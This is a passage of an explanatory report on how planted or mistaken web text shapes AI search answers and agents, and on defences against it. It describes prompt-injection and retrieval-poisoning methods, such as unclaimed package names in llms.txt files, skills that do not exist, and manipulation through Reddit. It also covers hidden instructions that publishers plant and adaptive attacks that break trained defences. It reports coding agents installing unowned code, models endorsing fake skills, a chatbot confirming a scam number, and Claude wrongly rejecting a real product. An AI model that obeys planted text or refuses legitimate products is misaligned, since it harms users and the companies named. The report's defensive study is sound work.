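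Google told the Post that its AI Overviews direct people to official information for common types of search, and that it had acted on several of the numbers and was working on rarer queries. OpenAI said that many of the pages behind the cruise number seemed to be gone, but that ChatGPT could take time to reflect this. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (March 2026) relays a Wired report that AI Overviews were still giving out fraudulent numbers.

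Some wrong answers about phone numbers come from the model alone. Willison (2024) discusses a man who used Google to find a number for Facebook support and came across a suspicious one, which fraudsters impersonating Meta had put online. He asked Meta's own chatbot whether the number was genuine. The chatbot wrongly confirmed that it was and said that Meta listed it as a support contact. Willison calls this "a total hallucination".

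A survey can easily mix the two causes. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, tested several assistants in *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. Perplexity and Google's AI Mode gave a number in 99% of cases and ChatGPT in 97%, so they rarely answered that they had none. The 36% in the title doesn't show how many callers would have reached a criminal, because it also counts numbers that a company gave up years ago and numbers with one wrong digit, most of which probably reach no one.

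Assistants can also send customers to the wrong website. Models sometimes invent a plausible address for a company, such as a login page the company never set up. An attacker can then register that address and wait for assistants to send people there, a fraud Unit 42 calls "phantom squatting". Security filters often rely on a site's history, and a newly registered address has none, so it won't be on any blocklist.

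An assistant can invent a web address without anyone planting text, and removing false pages from the web would not prevent this. Once an attacker puts a page at that address, however, a search engine can index the page and an assistant can retrieve it. If a later answer gives the address, it may be impossible to tell whether the assistant invented it or retrieved it.

### Agents that pay and install

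When an assistant only answers questions, the customer still has a chance to notice an odd company name on the card payment, as Rivlin did, but an agent that can spend money or install software may act before anyone checks.

Forcepoint found payment instructions on web pages in April 2026, but this doesn't show that any agent has paid. A planted page could also harm a supplier without containing a command. If the page announces that Brackenholt has changed banks, the bakery's agent might send the money for an invoice to the new account. The bakery would have paid, Brackenholt would still be owed the money, and each might blame the other.

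The clearest evidence of agents acting on published text involves files that nobody had tampered with. In August 2026, researchers at an Israeli start-up reported scanning 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports that they found 8,265 llms.txt files and longer llms-full.txt versions. On 120 of the sites, about 2% of those scanned, one file named a domain or software package that nobody had registered. A package is a bundle of code that developers download by name from a public registry, so whoever registers an unclaimed name decides what they receive.

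The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that only contacted their server. Within an hour, the server received a response from a machine at a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from start-ups. Each response included a record of the programs that had started the installation, and these records showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Ars Technica also reports that at least one misconfigured site was sending visitors to real malware.

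In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) quotes Alon Hertz, one of the researchers: "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them". A company may have written a harmless instruction in its docs in good faith, but the instruction becomes dangerous when a stranger claims a name it refers to. The company is then both publisher and named organisation, because its customers run an attacker's code on its recommendation. This differs from a prompt injection, in which someone plants a malicious instruction.

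Hertz's report doesn't show how often this happens. Qian and colleagues point out that it has no comparison with agents that worked without the files, and nobody has independently replicated it. They also cite a study in which 97% of domains with an llms.txt file received no recorded request for it in May 2026, and another in which 15 coding tools never requested the file on their own in 45 trials. Most of these files therefore seem to have little influence now, but the exceptions can be serious, as the responses from inside large companies show.

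A company may also have an llms.txt file without having thought about it. When webhosting.today checked 110 hosting-industry domains with such a file, three plugins had written 28 of the files. One of those plugins creates the file by default. None of the 110 domains had a control that would detect a change. If an attacker gained access to one of these sites, a false statement of the kind Qian and colleagues tested could stay in the file for a long time.

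### Package names that models invent

An agent can also install an attacker's package if the attacker publishes it under a name that a model made up. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an experiment in which Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which non-existent packages they recommended repeatedly. One was "huggingface-cli", which borrows the name of the AI company Hugging Face. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. The count doesn't show how many downloads resulted from a model's advice.

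By 2026, attackers could use the same mistake against agents. Forkast reports tests of "HalluSquatting", in which researchers registered names that models tended to invent. Up to 85% of requests for code repositories and up to 100% of skill installations led to an invented name. (A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability.) These are the highest rates across different models and wordings, so typical rates must be lower. Coding tools including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI ran the researchers' code on test machines.

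Invented names can also spread through documents. *Agent Skills Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, from the security company Aikido, describes a package name that a model made up and that spread to many skill files because people copied them without checking. Other agents read those files and tried to use the package. An Aikido researcher registered the name before an attacker did, and nobody was harmed. The invented name reaches such agents as retrieved text, although no one planted it to deceive.

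### A test of false acceptance and false rejection

Chen and colleagues added a test of software installation to SearchGEO. They asked models to recommend skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, for ten high-stakes tasks. Each model saw either genuine search results or a set in which three apparently unrelated sources praised a skill that didn't exist. They also ran the attack on two other systems, Anthropic Skills and Hermes Agent. This gave 18 matched cases, six per system, covering travel, email, payroll, cloud infrastructure, customer records and trading.

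| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invented skill | 0 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Denied the real product, genuine results | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not reported |
| Gave no useful answer, genuine results | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not reported |

In all ten attacks on the OpenClaw tasks, GPT-5.4 mini also printed the exact command for installing the invented skill, though it had resisted nearly every attack in the main SearchGEO test. Hidden text almost never worked in that test, but it succeeded in all four OpenClaw cases where the researchers tried it on this model.

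Chen and colleagues do not establish why the model did so much worse, but a data void may be part of the reason. GPT-5.4 mini searched little in the main test and seems to have relied on what it had learned about established products. It may have learned much less about skills for recently released agents. If so, a model's good results on familiar subjects do not reliably predict how it will treat a company or product that is new to it.

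Claude Sonnet made the opposite mistake. Given only genuine search results, it told users in eight of ten cases that OpenClaw, or installing skills for it, was fabricated or unsafe. The false rejections disappeared when the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the agent would only read information, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight, but Claude still gave no useful answer in 75% of cases. It also made no false rejections in three clean trials with Hermes and eight with ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. These samples are very small, and the 80% figure is weak evidence of how often Claude rejects legitimate products in general.

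A false rejection is a false claim about the organisation named, and there is no attacker or planted page to remove. A developer who is told that OpenClaw doesn't exist will probably look elsewhere. Attackers can also benefit from a model's caution. Chen and colleagues note that if a category fills up with invented brands, a defensive agent may reject the genuine ones too. This could happen to Velmora because it is a newcomer.

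Some rejections of genuine products are worth the cost. If a product has a probability *p* of being malicious, installing it would cause a loss *L* if it is, and rejecting it would lose a benefit *V* if it is genuine, rejection is the better choice when

$$p\,L > (1-p)\,V$$

The result depends on whose benefit is included in *V*. Suppose a skill has a 5% chance of being malicious, in which case it would cost the user $400, so the expected loss from installing it is $20. If it is genuine, it is worth $10 more to the user than the next best option, and the sale is worth $40 to the company that makes it. An operator that counts only the user's benefit calculates an expected benefit of 0.95 × $10 = $9.50 and rejects the skill. If it also counted the company's $40, it would calculate 0.95 × $50 = $47.50 and accept.

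An operator has good reasons to put its users first, particularly when the danger is malicious code on their machines. But a safety test that records only the fakes a model accepts will miss the real companies that the model wrongly rejects.

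## Publishers and platforms whose pages carry the text

If the assistant repeats the marketer's comment about leaking trays, its answer links to the café owners' forum. Years of useful posts by other people make the comment look credible, and the forum's name appears beside a claim its owner never made. Brackenholt may blame the forum, and a buyer who later learns the claim was false may trust the forum less.

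Assistants rely heavily on user-written sites. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech cite an industry analysis of more than four billion citations that found Reddit was the most cited domain across ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews and Perplexity. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Harold Triedman, one of the researchers, says that language models "export their trust" to moderation on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Volunteers do much of that moderation, and a volunteer may be the only person who looks at a comment before it appears in an assistant's answer.

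Readers often don't open the link. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. When a buyer stays on the results page, the forum loses the visit, and the buyer sees the forum's name but not the replies, where another café owner may have contradicted the comment.

### How outsiders get text onto a page

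On Reddit and similar forums, an outsider can only add a post or a reply, and text near the top of a thread is more likely to appear in a search snippet. On Wikipedia, an outsider can rewrite the article, so a reader would not notice that the planted sentence has a different author.

Advertising in comments can be hard to recognise. Slashdot's *Companies Are Using Reddit To Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reproduces a forum moderator's account of how agencies work. Someone posts a broad question on which many members have opinions, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. Genuine replies make the thread popular, and the agency then adds its client's name in a few places. The accounts have ordinary posting histories, and some belong to real people whom the agency pays.

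The same moderator gave 404 Media another example. A member asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app. Once the thread had attracted comments, the member edited the original post to add a link to the app, which a check on the day the thread appeared would have missed. The moderator believes the app's makers were behind the post.

False wiki text can also last a long time. Zhang and colleagues describe a single editor on Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that nobody exposed for more than a decade. The case did not involve AI search, but it shows that an encyclopaedia's general reliability is weak evidence that its most obscure pages are accurate. Those pages may be the only ones a search finds on an unusual subject.

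Contributed and sponsored articles, which the publisher hosts under its own address, are a third route for adversarial text. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes a market for "parasite SEO", in which people attach their product to a page that already ranks well. The paid rankings on Bilibili and Baijiahao work similarly. Contributors are also responsible for many of the hidden instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Those in job advertisements and similar material were on only 25 hosts, while the much rarer ones in comments were on 81. A publisher that sells space or invites contributions has more opportunity to check the text than a forum with thousands of daily comments, so it has less excuse for carrying adversarial content.

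An attacker can also break into a site or misuse its upload page, as fraudsters did when they put false phone numbers on university and government websites. The publisher never agreed to host the text and may not know it is there. Zhang and colleagues warn that an operator who blocks Reddit, Wikipedia and other sites where anyone can post would still miss these pages.

### The supplements forum that restricted its topics

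Around the end of May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental treatments, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators said companies selling these products were posting to influence AI answers. They also complained about a surge of interest in peptides and heavy use of AI on the forum.

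Zhang and colleagues write that the forum recognised the attack and changed its moderation after publicity about their research. However, 404 Media reported the ban about a week before it covered the study. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* reports that the moderators attributed the change to coordinated marketing in a forum about health. The moderators may have known of an early draft, but their explanation suggests that the ban was a response to spam rather than to the paper.

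The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) lists the campaign in a database of AI incidents. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it does not independently confirm what the moderators saw.

The ban also stops honest members from starting discussions about these treatments. The moderator quoted by Slashdot called the risk of over-moderation "very real". Tingwei Zhang, another of the Cornell Tech researchers, told 404 Media that a planted recommendation can look just like a genuine one, and that a moderator can't ban restaurant recommendations just because a language model might read them. Reddit replied that it has detected manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them, but that check would not stop an agency that pays real people.

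Zhang considers this more the AI companies' problem than the forums', which seems fair. A forum can reasonably let a stranger recommend a product, because its members can question the stranger and read the replies. The operator of an assistant turns the comment into a recommendation for someone who may never see the thread.

### A fake compound in answers to 460 questions

After hearing about the changes in moderation, Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect a planted comment could have in this field. They collected posts from the previous two years on subreddits such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides to find people deciding whether to take something. They kept questions about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence of effectiveness. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the posts as first-person questions, then removed near-duplicates, leaving 460 questions.

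The researchers simulated the search snippets, as in their earlier tests, but this time only for Co-STORM. The planted text was a short personal story in which a supposed user found the original compound disappointing, switched to a second, nonexistent compound and felt better.

| Stage | Questions | Share of all 460 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent received the planted text | 99 | 21.5% |
| The agent cited it | 97 | 21.1% |
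| The report named the fake compound | 46 | 10.0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the last row as recommendations, but the test counted any mention of the name. In their published example, the user asks what taking a certain compound is like. The unaltered report gives review figures, including that 19% of users found the compound less effective. The altered report adds that "some" of them switched to the fake compound and got better results. The agent turned one invented story into the experience of several people and attached it to a genuine statistic. A reader would probably take this as evidence for the fake compound, even though the report doesn't directly recommend it.

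The 10% assumes that the planted comment is still on the page when the agent searches. If a comment survives moderation with probability *s*, the expected rate is

$$\Pr[\text{mention}] = s \times 0.215 \times 0.465 \approx 0.10\,s$$

If moderators remove 80% of such comments before a search engine records them, the rate falls to 2%. But an attacker can post several comments. If ten comments each have an independent 20% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, which brings the rate back to about 9%. Moderators who have caught one comment would probably recognise the next, so ten attempts would raise the rate by less than this.

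Nobody has measured *s*, the survival rate of planted comments. Zhang and colleagues did not test how long such comments last, and their experiment does not show whether the ban on r/biohackers worked. They cite research that found Reddit communities with more established institutions moderate misinformation more, while others consistently upvote unreliable material. Because communities differ in this way, a single survival rate for the whole site would mean little.

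### Answers that misreport what a publisher wrote

An assistant can also credit a publisher with something that appears nowhere on its pages. This is called false attribution, and it can happen without an attacker.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest international tests of how assistants handle news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and other broadcasters, a total of 22 organisations from 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked each assistant to use the reporting of whichever broadcaster was asking, where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

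The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. In answer to a question added by the BBC, Perplexity rewrote a union leader's words from a BBC report but kept them in quotation marks. It also supplied two quotations that the journalists couldn't find.

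These errors can hurt both the publisher and the organisation in the story. According to the EBU report, ChatGPT told a BBC journalist that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the crime. The BBC's name appeared beside this error, although the BBC article ChatGPT cited had correctly reported that the new investigation began earlier, while his appeal was under way. The journalist called the answer "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and expected it to lead to a complaint.

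In a separate BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. Respondents may not act as they say they would, but the finding helps explain why publishers care about errors that AI introduces when summarising their work.

The 31% includes answers with no sources, so it is not a rate of false attribution alone. The judges worked for the broadcasters whose material they were checking, and the prompts asked the assistants to favour a particular broadcaster, which most users don't do. The models tested are also out of date. Among the answers that the BBC rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, though the first round had used paid versions of some assistants.

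Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending queries into Google and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 separate claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages.

| Result of the comparison | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% | A director's first Oscar |
| The cited pages support it in looser terms | 4.4% | When the Oscars ceremony would end |
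| The cited pages conflict | 1.4% | The release year of a film |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | That the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
| No cited page covers the claim | 7.0% | Which company sells tickets for a festival |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. An average overview contained about 13 claims, so between one and two of them were unsupported. People rechecked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 98, including all those they checked from the last three rows.

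The method could understate false attribution because it counts a claim as supported if any cited page supports it. It would miss, for example, a fact from one newspaper that the overview credits to another. It could also overstate false attribution, because the researchers did not collect text from Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and similar platforms, where some of the missing support may be. As a result, the audit provides the least evidence about the sites where strangers can most easily add text. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone received 12.8% of all citations.

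Better sources would not solve this problem, because source quality was only weakly related to whether a claim matched its sources. The cited websites had higher credibility scores than the ordinary results on the same page (0.732 against 0.611 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the link between quality and accuracy was weak, so a well-known newspaper's name beside a sentence is weak evidence that the newspaper reported it.

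An answer can also match its sources but leave out something important. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an audit of AI Overviews on baby care and pregnancy, which found that the vast majority of the overviews omitted basic medical safeguards. If a hospital's page contains a warning and the overview doesn't, a reader may assume the hospital never gave one.

### Was it planted, or did the model make a mistake?

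The first step is to compare the answer with the linked page.

| What the linked page contains | Likely source of the problem | Tray example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, in the publisher's own article | The publisher, if the claim is false | The magazine reports leaks after a faulty test |
| The claim, in text that an outsider added | The outsider | The marketer's comment on the forum |
| Similar words with another meaning | The model | A café owner's joke about soup-proof shoes becomes a safety warning |
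| Nothing that supports the claim | Usually the model | The answer credits the magazine with a leak it never reported |

Real cases of the third kind include the AI Overview that recommended glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. In the EBU study, Gemini answered a serious question with lines from a satirical Radio France programme and presented them as fact. Nobody wrote the joke or the programme to deceive an AI system.

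An audit that checks only whether answers match their sources would mark an answer repeating the marketer's comment as accurate, because the claim is on the page. Neither the EBU study nor Xu and colleagues tested for planted text, so their error rates don't measure how common it is. The rates are still a useful baseline. Assistants often misreport sources without an attacker, so a false claim beside a publisher's name is not enough to show that someone planted it.

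The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret because the page may have changed since the assistant fetched it, or the claim may come from a page that the answer does not cite, as happened in the Bing tests by Nestaas and colleagues. Telling these two cases apart would require the operator's logs.

The cause also determines what the publisher can do. A forum can delete a planted comment, although assistants may keep citing it for a few days. If the model made the mistake, the publisher has nothing to delete, and its page may already contain the correct information.

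### Instructions that publishers plant themselves

Some publishers put instructions to AI systems on their own pages, partly because their other controls are weak. A robots.txt file lists pages that automated visitors should not access, but Khodayari and colleagues note that AI agents don't consistently obey it. When Xu and colleagues collected their data, publishers could keep a page out of AI Overviews only by using settings that also affected how it appeared in ordinary search.

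The main types of instruction in the survey by Khodayari and colleagues were data protection (4,093 of 15,387 instructions) and identifying AI bots (3,096). One instruction can belong to several types.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Protect personal information | 2,141 | 1,501 |
| Protect copyright | 2,051 | 357 |
| Make an AI system identify itself in its reply | 2,499 | 228 |
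| Lure an AI system into a revealing action | 598 | 18 |

One job advertisement contains an instruction for any AI assistant that drafts an application to include a phrase that reveals that AI was used. Another website has an instruction for the visiting system to request a particular page and send the name of its model. Other publishers state in plain language that they forbid AI training, and some add an instruction to return random numbers.

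The 1,501 hosts probably reflect fewer than 1,501 separate decisions. One template, which tells a model to repeat a fixed text forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, and a custom header called X-LLM appeared on 1,017. Khodayari and colleagues don't connect the two figures, but the figures are so close that a single tool or hosting company may account for most of these cases.

There is little evidence that such instructions protect anything. In the researchers' tests, small models followed 4.2% of the instructions across all page formats, and closed models followed 0.6%. The tests mixed defensive and hostile instructions and asked only for summaries, so they give no separate rate for data protection. Instructions in headers often don't reach a model. Even if a model follows a ban on training while it summarises a page, another program can still copy that page into a training collection.

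Identifying bots is a more realistic aim, because a single tell-tale phrase is useful evidence. Its absence proves almost nothing. Suppose that half of all job applicants use an AI agent, that 4% of those agents follow the hidden instruction and that no human does. After an application arrives without the phrase, the probability that an agent wrote it is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.96}{0.5\times 0.96+0.5}\approx 0.49$$

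which is barely lower than before.

When a defensive instruction works, it can affect people who never copied anything. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that the targets include search agents as well as bulk scrapers. If the trade magazine tells AI systems to return nonsense, the bakery's purchasing manager may get a useless answer. If the assistant drops the magazine and keeps the forum thread, Brackenholt loses the independent test that would have contradicted the marketer's comment. A model might also treat the magazine's instruction as a sign of manipulation and distrust the page, much as Claude models penalised brands in *The Injection Paradox*. Nobody has tested whether a publisher's defences harm the companies it writes about in this way.

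Khodayari and colleagues would prefer a standard that lets publishers state their terms in a form that software can read and operators must respect. Qian and colleagues explain that the llms.txt file sets no permissions, so it doesn't do this.

Other publishers restrict access. 404 Media requires readers to register to read some articles, saying it writes for people, not AI scrapers. A registration requirement is easier to enforce than a request in a page's code, but it may keep an assistant from finding the report on r/biohackers while the promotional posts remain open to everyone.

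## Defences at each stage, and what they cost

A forum can delete the marketer's comment, but only the operator and the model's developer can change how an assistant uses text it has already fetched. They can keep a page out of the context, train the model to ignore instructions in it, or change how much the answer relies on it. Brackenholt can't deploy any of these defences, and some could hurt it. A filter that wrongly blocks its product page removes the company from the answer, much as a campaign for Velmora would.

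The table follows the order in which planted text meets the defences, except for the last row, which concerns the software around the model.

| Defence | Works against | Who can deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out sites that anyone can write to | Both instructions and false evidence | Operator |
| Screen each page before it enters the context | Mostly instructions | Operator |
| Train the model to ignore instructions in documents | Instructions | Model developer, or an operator with an open model |
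| Represent instructions and data differently inside the model | Instructions | Model developer, or an operator with an open model |
| Answer from each source separately, then combine the answers | Both | Operator |
| Demote pages that use sales techniques | False evidence, mainly promotion | Operator |
| Count a repeated claim once | False evidence | Operator |
| Add a warning to the prompt | Both | Operator |
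| Keep retrieved text from choosing actions | Instructions, but only where they lead to actions | Operator |

### Leaving out sites that anyone can write to

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech blocked eight domains with user-generated content and ran the research agent Co-STORM on their 176 questions again. Blocking keeps out any text planted on those sites, whatever it contains. The agent didn't search for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. A grading model's score for the reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

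That probably understates the loss. The researchers point out that the grade mainly reflects how well the model writes, and that their measure of source diversity doesn't fully capture what is distinctive about personal anecdotes. A bakery that wants to know how trays hold up with hot soup would lose the café owners' comments, and no manufacturer's page is likely to replace them. Most of a small supplier's independent praise may be on forums. The block also does nothing about paid articles or false phone numbers on a university's website.

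### Screening each page

An operator can instead judge pages one at a time. One common filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity filtering catches the garbled strings that some automated attacks produce. The Cornell Tech researchers tested it and two related methods on 300 genuine snippets and 300 with planted text. The best of the three had an AUROC of 0.675, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The planted text was more fluent than the genuine comments, so a filter that discards high-perplexity text would tend to remove genuine comments and keep planted ones.

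A second language model could check each snippet for manipulation. Checking only user-generated pages would increase the three research agents' model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. These figures don't measure how accurately the model would detect manipulation. A small dedicated classifier would need less compute, but Zhang and colleagues know of no labelled collection of planted and genuine comments to train it on.

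Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, combined several signals into an admission rule. Their program goes through the first 100 search results and gives each page a risk score:

$$s=\sigma\big(b+\beta_1 r+\beta_2 a+\beta_3 i+\beta_4 ar+\beta_5 ir\big)$$

Here *r* is the page's relevance to the query, *a* measures signs of search spam, such as a title stuffed with the query's words, and *i* measures how much the text resembles an instruction. The function *σ* turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the program learns *b* and the *β* weights from examples. The two products let the weight of a suspicious sign depend on the page's relevance. The program skips any page that scores above about 0.974 and moves down the list until it has ten pages.

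The test used 300 questions and a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. The researchers used four methods to build pages containing instructions, such as copying a relevant abstract and adding an instruction at the end. With keyword search, the rule reduced the share of planted pages that reached the top ten from 94.1% to 15.8%. Across three search methods, the relative reduction was 83.2% to 83.7%, and the ranking of genuine pages hardly changed. The rule wrongly held back 0.59% to 0.65% of clean results, slightly more than the 0.5% limit the researchers had set on separate data.

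This is a good result for exposure, but the filter has not yet been shown to affect answers. In a follow-up with 104 planted pages, there were no confirmed cases of two small models obeying the planted instructions, even without the filter, so it had no confirmed attacks to prevent. The attackers in the test didn't adapt to the rule. With one search method, half of the planted requests that looked like ordinary questions about the sentiment of a text still got through. A false review contains no instruction, so the rule could catch it only through signs of search spam.

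### How many honest pages a filter holds back

A false-alarm rate of 0.6% sounds negligible, but honest pages vastly outnumber planted ones in most searches. Let *π* be the share of pages that are planted, *c* the share of planted pages that a filter catches and *f* its false-alarm rate. Among the pages it holds back, the share that are really planted is

$$\frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Assume that the filter catches 83% of planted pages and wrongly holds back 0.6% of honest ones. For every million pages it checks:

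| Planted pages | Planted pages caught | Honest pages held back | Planted share of held-back pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 6,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 5,994 | 12% |
| 45,000 | 37,350 | 5,730 | 87% |

The first row uses the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues found hidden instructions in Common Crawl. At that rate, the filter holds back about 900 legitimate pages for each one with hidden instructions. The last row uses the 4.5% of cited pages that Tang and colleagues traced to accounts in a promotional network, in product categories that the network targets. Those pages contain claims rather than instructions, so the row assumes that the filter would detect them equally well. Most of the pages it held back would then be from the network. An operator might therefore reasonably screen questions about anti-wrinkle creams more strictly than questions about medieval history.

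*SearchInject* counts a page once for every query that returns it, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a low average could conceal repeated blocking of one publisher. Suppose a filter always blocks one honest page in 167 and never blocks the rest. Its false-alarm rate is still 0.6%, but if the blocked page is Brackenholt's product page, no buyer's assistant that uses the filter will ever read it. Nobody would tell Brackenholt, and the answers would look normal.

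### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

If a planted instruction gets past the filters, the next defence is the model itself. The earlier experiments on roles showed that labels alone don't reliably separate instructions from data, so developers combine them with training. In the SecAlign family of defences, developers give untrusted text its own message type and train the model to read that text without following any instructions in it.

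The training examples are simple to make. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) takes a task with a document, such as summarising an article, and inserts an unrelated instruction into the document. The original model generates two answers, one to the real task without the insertion and one to the inserted instruction. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The trained model needs no extra computation to answer a question.

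Meta-SecAlign did very well against fixed attacks, but researchers who adapted their attacks to the defence then broke it more than 95% of the time. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trace part of the weakness to the training formula, which measures progress against the original, undefended model. They replace it with

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[R_{\text{new}}(\text{injected})-R_{\text{old}}(\text{clean})\big]\Big),\qquad R(d)=\log\frac{p(\text{right answer}\mid d)}{p(\text{hijacked answer}\mid d)}$$

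Here *R*(*d*) measures how strongly a model that has read document *d* prefers the answer to the real task over the answer to the injected task. *R*_new comes from the model in training and *R*_old from the original model. The constant *β* sets the strength of the comparison. The older formula is the same except that the original model also reads the injected document.

Suppose the original model, given the injected document, is nine times as likely to produce the hijacked answer as the right one. Given the clean document, it is 99 times as likely to produce the right one. Partway through training, the new model is equally likely to produce either answer from the injected document. With *β* = 1, the older formula gives a loss of −log 0.9, or about 0.1, because the new model is already much better than the original was under attack. The new formula gives −log 0.01, or about 4.6, because the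 new model is still far worse than the original was without an attack, so training keeps pushing it towards the right answer.

The second change was to train on stronger attacks. An attacking model writes injections and revises them based on the defended model's responses, and training uses the best of 240 candidates. The researchers tested the result on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent uses tools such as email, and allowed the attacker 800 attempts per task. The attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Performance did not noticeably decline on nine ordinary benchmarks. Chen, Peng and colleagues have released the model and the training data, so an operator can use them without paying to generate the attacks again.

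*SecOPD* (2026) reports another large improvement, with the strongest adaptive attack succeeding about a tenth as often as it did against the previous best defence. Its method gives feedback on each token instead of the whole answer, which helps when a model does the real task and then adds an injected sentence at the end. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that nobody can rely on a model to be secure. That view, which David C holds in a milder form, now looks too pessimistic about what training can achieve, although an 8.8% failure rate is still too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

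Training can also miss attacks that differ in form from its examples. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of immediate injections from 18.7% to zero. But when the planted instruction told the model to wait for a later message, 11.8% of attacks still succeeded. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history, and a user message triggered it. *RAISED* (2026) notes a related gap in a version called SecAlign++, which was tested on agents that use tools but trained on examples without tool calls.

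None of this training targets false evidence. The preferred answer in each example is the one the original model gave after reading the document without the injection. If that document contained a made-up report of leaking trays, the preferred answer could repeat it.

### Rotating the embeddings of retrieved text

*ASIDE* gives instructions and data different embeddings by rotating the embedding of every token in the data. Each embedding is a list of numbers, which the software splits into pairs. It then turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation preserves the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them, and therefore the relationships among words, but the model can distinguish data tokens from instruction tokens from the first layer onward.

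The researchers applied this to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on ordinary tasks, without examples of attacks. Average injection success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45% to 36% on another. Utility mostly stayed about the same. The method adds no parameters, but it requires modifying and fine-tuning the model, and the software must track which text is data.

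The gains are smaller than those from training on strong attacks, but the comparison isn't direct, and a developer could use both methods. A rotated token still passes through the same attention as the instructions, so the model gets a better clue about the text's origin but may not use it. Rotation also doesn't change the meaning of a false complaint.

### Answering from each source separately

To defend against false evidence, the operator has to change how the assistant combines its sources. RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved passage alone and then aggregates the answers, so one planted passage can't affect how the model reads the others. In a simple vote, the bakery's assistant might get "Brackenholt" from the product page and the magazine and "Velmora" from the forum thread, so "Brackenholt" would win.

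Zhang, Xin and colleagues included RobustRAG in their benchmark of poisoning attacks, along with TrustRAG, which also filters out suspicious passages. These are their results on the original Natural Questions collection:

| | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, attack success | 62% | 31% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG, correct answers | 27% | 43% | 68% |
| Stronger CorruptRAG, attack success | 88% | 26% | 4% |
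| Stronger CorruptRAG, correct answers | 4% | 46% | 70% |
| Phantom, correct answers | 99% | 84% | 82% |

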